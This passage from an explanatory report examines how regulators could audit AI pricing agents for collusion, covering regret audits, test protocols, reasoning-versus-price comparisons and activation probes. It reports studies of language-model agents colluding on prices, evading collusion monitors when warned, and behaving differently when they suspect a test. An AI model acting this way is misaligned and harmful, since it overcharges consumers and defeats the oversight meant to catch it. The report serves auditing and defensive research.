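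Hartline, Wang and Zhang tested whether this happens with programs that nobody has set up to deceive. They ran 100 simulations of the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, each with two Q-learning programs that had no memory and used their true costs. Each simulation lasted a million periods, and the programs could choose from 19 prices. In most runs the programs settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

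The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost, but only about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would fail the seller, while one who thought the cost could be 0.3 would pass it. More data wouldn't solve this, because the records of this overcharging seller look like those of an honest seller with higher costs. By that market's demand formula, a price of 0.60 is the best reply to a price of 0.65 for a seller with a cost of about 0.26.

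The simulation also leaves out the margin of error. If the programs spread their random prices evenly, the published formula gives a margin of about 150 at 95 percent confidence, in a market where no seller could earn even 1 per period. Every seller would therefore still fail the full pass rule after a million periods. The simulation suggests that the estimates can be informative long before the mathematical guarantee applies, but it doesn't test the complete audit.

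*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* recommends that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and suggests requiring software vendors to log the costs that sellers enter. Its audit method assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout the audit. This assumption may fit hotel rooms better than petrol, whose wholesale price changes constantly.

### Lawful prices and rivals' reactions

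The audit would fail sellers that collude tacitly, even though competition law mostly allows tacit collusion. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, says courts tolerate it because parallel prices are ambiguous evidence and because the possible remedies, such as having judges regulate prices, would do more harm than good. Judge Stephen Breyer asked in a 1988 case how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

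The audit would in effect impose that order. A firm can comply more easily with a program than with a manager, because it can install a program known to have low calibrated regret. Sethi likewise argues that pricing algorithms help courts get around both problems. Hartline and colleagues present the audit as a possible new legal standard, so it is intended to reach conduct that is now lawful.

A related objection is that regret is calculated as if rivals' prices were fixed, which is unrealistic in a repeated market. A headphone seller that undercuts 1.93 loses money overall if its rival retaliates. Policy regret, a measure from computer science, takes such reactions into account, and a seller that holds its price at 1.93 may have no policy regret. Hartline and colleagues reject the measure for this reason. They regard high prices that depend on rivals' reactions as collusion, which an audit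 based on policy regret could miss.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) points out that a record of prices shows only one path through a program's strategy, not how the program would respond in situations that never arose. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so the records may contain no punishment. An advantage of holding rivals' prices fixed is that the regret audit can still catch the seller, because it checks for price cuts that would have been profitable at those prices but that the seller didn't make.

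It also catches sellers that punish nobody. In the earlier example of a slow headphone seller at 1.64 and a fast one at 1.55, the slow seller has regret of about 0.017 and the fast one has none. The slow seller may be unable to change its price more than once a week, but Hartline counts a seller that commits to a high price as non-competitive, whatever its reasons. The 2025 paper adds that good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain, so a firm has no sensible business reason to use a bad one.

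That reply is less convincing for prices that are too low. If a new headphone seller charged 1.20 to attract customers while its rival charged 1.47, it would give up 0.078 in profit each period, more than a seller in a perfect cartel gives up. The audit would fail the seller for a discount that benefits shoppers and may pay off later. An auditor could avoid this by counting only the profit a seller could have gained by lowering its price, since a seller with nothing to gain from a price cut isn't holding its price up.

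### Honest records and shared information

The audit depends on the seller recording its prices, sales and probabilities truthfully. Hartline and colleagues say a seller could use cryptography to prove that it drew its prices from the probabilities it reported. This proof wouldn't cover the sales figures, but an online marketplace could check those against its own records.

Sellers can also cheat without falsifying any of these records. If both headphone sellers told their programs that a unit costs 1.53, the programs could compete perfectly and still arrive at 1.93. Both sellers would pass the audit if the auditor considered that cost plausible. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can't detect this from the records, but note that human sellers can already pretend to have high costs. They aim only to turn the new problems that algorithms cause into old ones.

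Regulators could ban programs from exchanging information about the market, even indirectly through their prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a complete ban would also rule out programs that compete well. They prove that in some games, a program with no calibrated regret must eventually use valuable information about its opponent when that opponent adapts gradually. In a simplified version of the proof, conditions favour one action in the first half of the game and another in the second. The best single action earns nothing, but a program with no calibrated regret earns at least 0.25 per period, and it must learn when to switch to do so. These games are worst cases and may not resemble real markets. The paper recommends tests on sellers' data, legal protection for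 programs that pass, and closer scrutiny of vendors that combine competitors' confidential information.

Shared software can also let coordinated bidders pass the audit. Xu and colleagues consider auction bidders whose bids vary in ways that an auditor can't explain. If the bidders use the same model, these variations may coincide, and the highest bid then tends to be lower, so the auctioneer receives less. An honest bidder with the same amount of unexplained variation already has some calibrated regret. In simulations, coordinating the variation didn't raise that regret, so an audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidder would also pass the coordinated ones. They conjecture that this holds generally but haven't proved it.

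They also tested 20 language models in simulated auctions. After removing the effects of everything an auditor could see, they found a weak correlation (0.053) between the bids of two agents running on the same model, and almost none between agents on different models.

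## Testing the agents and reading their reasoning

An auditor who can run the agent can test how it responds to prices no rival has charged. The auditor can also replay the same situation many times, reword the prompt or replace the rival. Language-model agents provide two more kinds of evidence: the reasoning they write before choosing a price, and the model's internal activity while it writes.

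### A test protocol

The following steps combine methods from separate experiments and are not an established standard. Nobody appears to have run all of them as a single audit.

1. Copy the agent exactly as the seller uses it, with the same model version, prompt and notes, and run it in a market without rivals. Fish and colleagues screened models this way. When Garra did the same, DeepSeek-V3 failed and DeepSeek-V3.1 passed. An agent that fails here may later overcharge through incompetence.
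2. Run the agent against a rival in a market where the auditor can calculate the competitive and joint-monopoly prices, as Fish and colleagues did. Record prices as well as profits, because sellers can overcharge so much that they lose money, like the GPT-5 nano agents in Lee's experiment. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that an agent should have to price near the competitive level to pass, and that earning no extra profit isn't enough.
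3. Change the rival. The same paper recommends testing against copies of the agent and against programs known to collude or compete. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varied the rival by pairing patient agents with short-sighted ones and with Q-learners.
4. Change the number of sellers. That study tried two to five, and Lee and Park tried two and three.
5. Change the wording of the prompt, since a few lines made a large difference in the experiments of Fish and colleagues. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that prompts optimised for profit made collusion steadier, including in new markets similar to the ones used for optimisation. A seller that rewrites its prompt should therefore have to repeat the test.
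6. Force each seller in turn to cut its price, and compare the rival's reply with the most profitable short-term reply, as Tran and Yu did with language models.
7. Repeat each condition often enough to estimate how often the agent overcharges.

The last step matters because runs of the same market can end very differently. In Garra's experiment, 6 of 21 runs with the undercutting wording ended above the competitive price. With the profit wording, 16 of 21 did, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53 to 92 percent.

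Showing that an agent rarely overcharges takes more runs. If it overcharges in a fraction r of runs, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. After 21 clean runs, an auditor could say with 95 percent confidence only that r is below 13 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 clean runs, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299. Garra's whole study cost about $100, so that many runs would be affordable with a cheap model, but Garra chose DeepSeek because GPT-4 would have cost too much.

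### Comparing an agent's reasons with its prices

Reading an agent's explanations would be much quicker than running hundreds of markets. Lee and Park tested whether collusion correlates with misleading explanations. They ran nine models in the headphone market with two sellers, and eight of those models with three sellers. All the sellers in a market used the same model. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the agents saw only the previous round's prices and their own cumulative profit. One prompt told the agents to pursue long-run profit, and the other included the same instruction plus a statement that a lower price might increase sales.

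For the two-seller markets, Lee and Park compared stated and actual causes in three steps:

1. Another language model read the agent's reasoning and listed every claim that one thing affects another, such as the rival's price affecting the agent's sales. Lee and Park kept the claims that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.
2. Statistical tests looked for such links in the record of prices, sales and profits. The main one, a Granger test, asks whether the past values of one variable help predict another better than that variable's own past does.
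3. A score measured how well the two sets of links agreed, with 1 for a perfect match. It covered four variables: the agent's price, sales and profit, and the rival's price.

Lee and Park measured intent separately. They used keywords in the agent's reasoning to label each round competitive, cooperative or neutral. They then labelled the agent's price competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above and neutral if the two were about equal. The intent gap between the two sets of labels is 0 when they occur in the same proportions and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

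The published collusion index for two sellers wrongly uses a competitive profit of 0.183 and a joint-monopoly profit of 0.316. The demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. As a result, competitive pricing would score 0.30 and joint-monopoly pricing would score 1.16, which is also the highest score the paper reports for any round. The second column below corrects this error. The three-seller benchmarks are about right.

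| Model | Collusion index, two sellers (corrected) | Collusion index, three sellers | Match between stated and actual causes, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.69 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
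| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.29 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −1.38 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.66 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.90 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Across the nine models, the match had no reliable relationship with collusion. GPT-5 described the causes most accurately and still earned more than the competitive profit in both markets, so accurate reasoning doesn't rule out collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most and had the second-lowest match, but its intent gap was small, meaning that what it said about cooperating was roughly in line with its prices.

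The correction weakens some of the paper's other conclusions. Lee and Park report that all three proprietary models (GPT-5 and the two Claude models) colluded less when a third seller joined. On the corrected scale, GPT-5's level of collusion barely changed and Haiku's rose slightly, though with 6 to 10 runs per model, such small differences could be due to chance.

These results show that accurate explanations are not a sign of innocence. A regulator that looked for inaccurate explanations would have found GPT-5 the least suspicious. But the paper's title goes too far in saying that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect collusion". Lee and Park write that a regulator could identify coordination from the reasoning of the collusive Claude models. None of the six open models used any cooperative language, and on the corrected scale none of them earned more than the competitive profit with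 two sellers. An agent's written reasoning may therefore be useful evidence alongside its prices. The study did not have anyone judge from the reasoning alone whether a market was collusive, so it gives no rate of missed cases or false alarms.

The match score is also a poor measure of why an agent chose its price. Three of the six pairs of variables don't include the agent's own price, and the demand formula guarantees some of the other links, such as the effect of its price on its sales. An agent that understands the market can therefore score well whatever its motive. Fish and colleagues' implantation method tests a stated reason more directly, by rewriting an agent's plans and observing the next price.

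Successful collusion can also lower the score. In one three-seller run, Sonnet's reasoning referred to every rival, but the Granger test found only one of the six possible links between sellers. In another run, Sonnet's price settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. A price that never moves gives the test nothing to predict, even if the agent keeps it high because of its rivals.

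The intent measure has similar problems. Two sellers that both hold their price at 1.93 count as neutral. The measure compares only overall proportions, so an agent could write about cooperating in exactly the rounds when it undercuts and still have no gap. Some of the three-seller scores don't follow from the paper's formula. In one GPT-5 run, all six links matched, which should give a score of 1, but the paper reports 0.68.

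### Looking inside the model

An agent may collude without writing anything about it, so researchers have looked for collusion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. They often measure a probe's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random colluding case a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

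In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) had committees of four agents discuss a decision and vote. In half of the runs, two agents had a private channel and secret instructions to push the worse option. Interpretability probes perfectly separated these runs from the others for all four open-weight models tested, even on subjects that weren't in the training data. The probes did worse on less similar tasks, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the best method caught only 38 percent of the collusion in those tasks.

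Pricing agents can collude without being told to, and probes are much less reliable in such cases. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on 480 rounds in which pairs of agents judged each other's work without enough information to check it, and counted 229 of the rounds as collusive. Three of the five detection methods did no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Reading the agents' justifications and reflections would have helped even less, since only 2 of the 229 rounds contained any reasoning about colluding. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agents in those rounds may have judged badly rather than colluded.

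Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, offer an explanation for the gap. They added agents that received the same instruction to collude, along with a note saying the agents had decided to refuse. A probe trained in the usual way didn't distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 without the instruction in the text, because it had mostly learned to recognise the instruction.

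They then trained a probe on agents that all had the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it. This probe still scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, so a model's activations contain some information about its decision. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it caught 45 percent of attempts. In the earlier example of 1,000 markets, a detector this accurate would catch 9 of the 20 collusive markets and wrongly flag about 10 of the others.

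In another of their tests, on agents that had colluded without being instructed to, a probe did no better than guessing, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.89. Text was the better evidence there because the agents had openly discussed colluding in their messages. Such open discussion was rare in the runs where Rose and colleagues examined justifications and reflections.

A probe needs labelled examples of collusion, which don't exist for tactics nobody has anticipated. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, avoid the need for labelled examples by translating activations into words the model is disposed to say. Their method flags a run when two agents share words that the others don't. It scored 0.92 on the committee task, compared with 0.99 for trained probes, but only 0.52 when agents had different roles, because honest agents with related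 jobs also share words. The words are weak evidence about a single agent. In one model, words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in the activations of 86 percent of colluders, but also in those of 33 percent of the same agents when they were instructed to be honest.

Rival sellers have similar roles, which suits this method. But it compares each pair with the agents outside the pair, so it can't work in a market with only two sellers, and it could easily miss collusion that involves every seller. The main experiments in all three studies also involve tasks such as committee votes, code reviews and card games, not pricing, so an auditor can't assume that the studies' error rates apply to a pricing agent.

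### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognises a test may price competitively until the test is over. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only under test conditions. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

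Considering the possibility may not have changed the model's behaviour. But if a pricing agent were equally suspicious, a clean result in a simulation would mostly show how it behaves when it thinks someone may be checking. Testers could discard the suspicious runs, but they would then need about 1,475 runs to get 59 in which the agent showed no suspicion. Even in some of those 59, the agent might have recognised the test without mentioning it.

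Probes can also miss more collusion when agents know they are being monitored. Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal activity. With the threshold unchanged, one version of their detector caught 71 percent of attempts, down from 87, and 55 percent when the colluders were also told to evade it. False alarms also nearly disappeared, because the warning lowered every agent's score. Resetting the threshold restored much of the lost detection. An agent trained to evade a probe might be harder to catch, but Mohsin and Rahman didn't test one.

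An auditor can estimate how much an agent's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior by running the same market with and without signs of a test, much as peralice did with Claude Fable 5.2. An auditor could also take a real price history from the seller's records, change the rival's latest price and ask the agent for its next one. This would look much less artificial than a market where every unit costs exactly $1. But it tests only one decision at a time, because the rest of the history no longer applies once the agent responds to the altered price.

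An agent that overcharges in a simulation gives the auditor a reason to investigate, but it might behave better in a real shop, where overcharging would hurt real customers. The auditor should therefore compare the agent's prices in the simulation with the prices it charged real customers.

### Who could run the tests

Different tests require different access:

| What the auditor needs | Who has it | What it allows |
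|---|---|---|
| The model version, prompt and notes | The seller or its software vendor | Simulated markets and forced price cuts |
| The written reasoning | The seller, if the model's developer discloses it | Comparing stated reasons with prices |
| The model's activations | The model's developer, or anyone running an open-weight model | Probes |
| A list of the agents that compete with each other | A regulator that can question every seller | Tests of the combinations found in real markets |

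A seller could carry out most of the protocol on its own agent, and so could an independent auditor with the seller's permission. Probes are harder to arrange because the group methods above need the activations of every agent. If rival sellers use closed models from different companies, no single company can supply all the activations.

A regulator might prefer to approve each agent once, as it might approve a car. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* discusses whether approval should cover a model in general or only a particular product, prompt, price scale and region. Narrow approval is more reliable, but it expires sooner because a new prompt can change the outcome.

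Even narrow approval of individual agents is weak evidence of how they will behave together in a market. An agent that prices competitively against one rival may follow another to a high price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found this leader-follower pricing between a larger and a smaller model. Xu and colleagues prove that tests examining only one agent's bids cannot detect some forms of coordination, however many bids they cover.

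Testing every combination of agents quickly becomes impractical. Ten approved agents can form 55 different two-seller markets, including those between copies of the same agent. If each agent has two prompts, the number rises to 210, and running each market 59 times takes more than 12,000 runs. With three sellers, the same agents and prompts can form 1,540 markets. A regulator could test only the combinations that actually compete, but sellers would have to disclose their agents and report any changes. When one seller switches to a new model, its rivals' agents face a competitor that nobody has tested them against, even though their own software hasn't changed.
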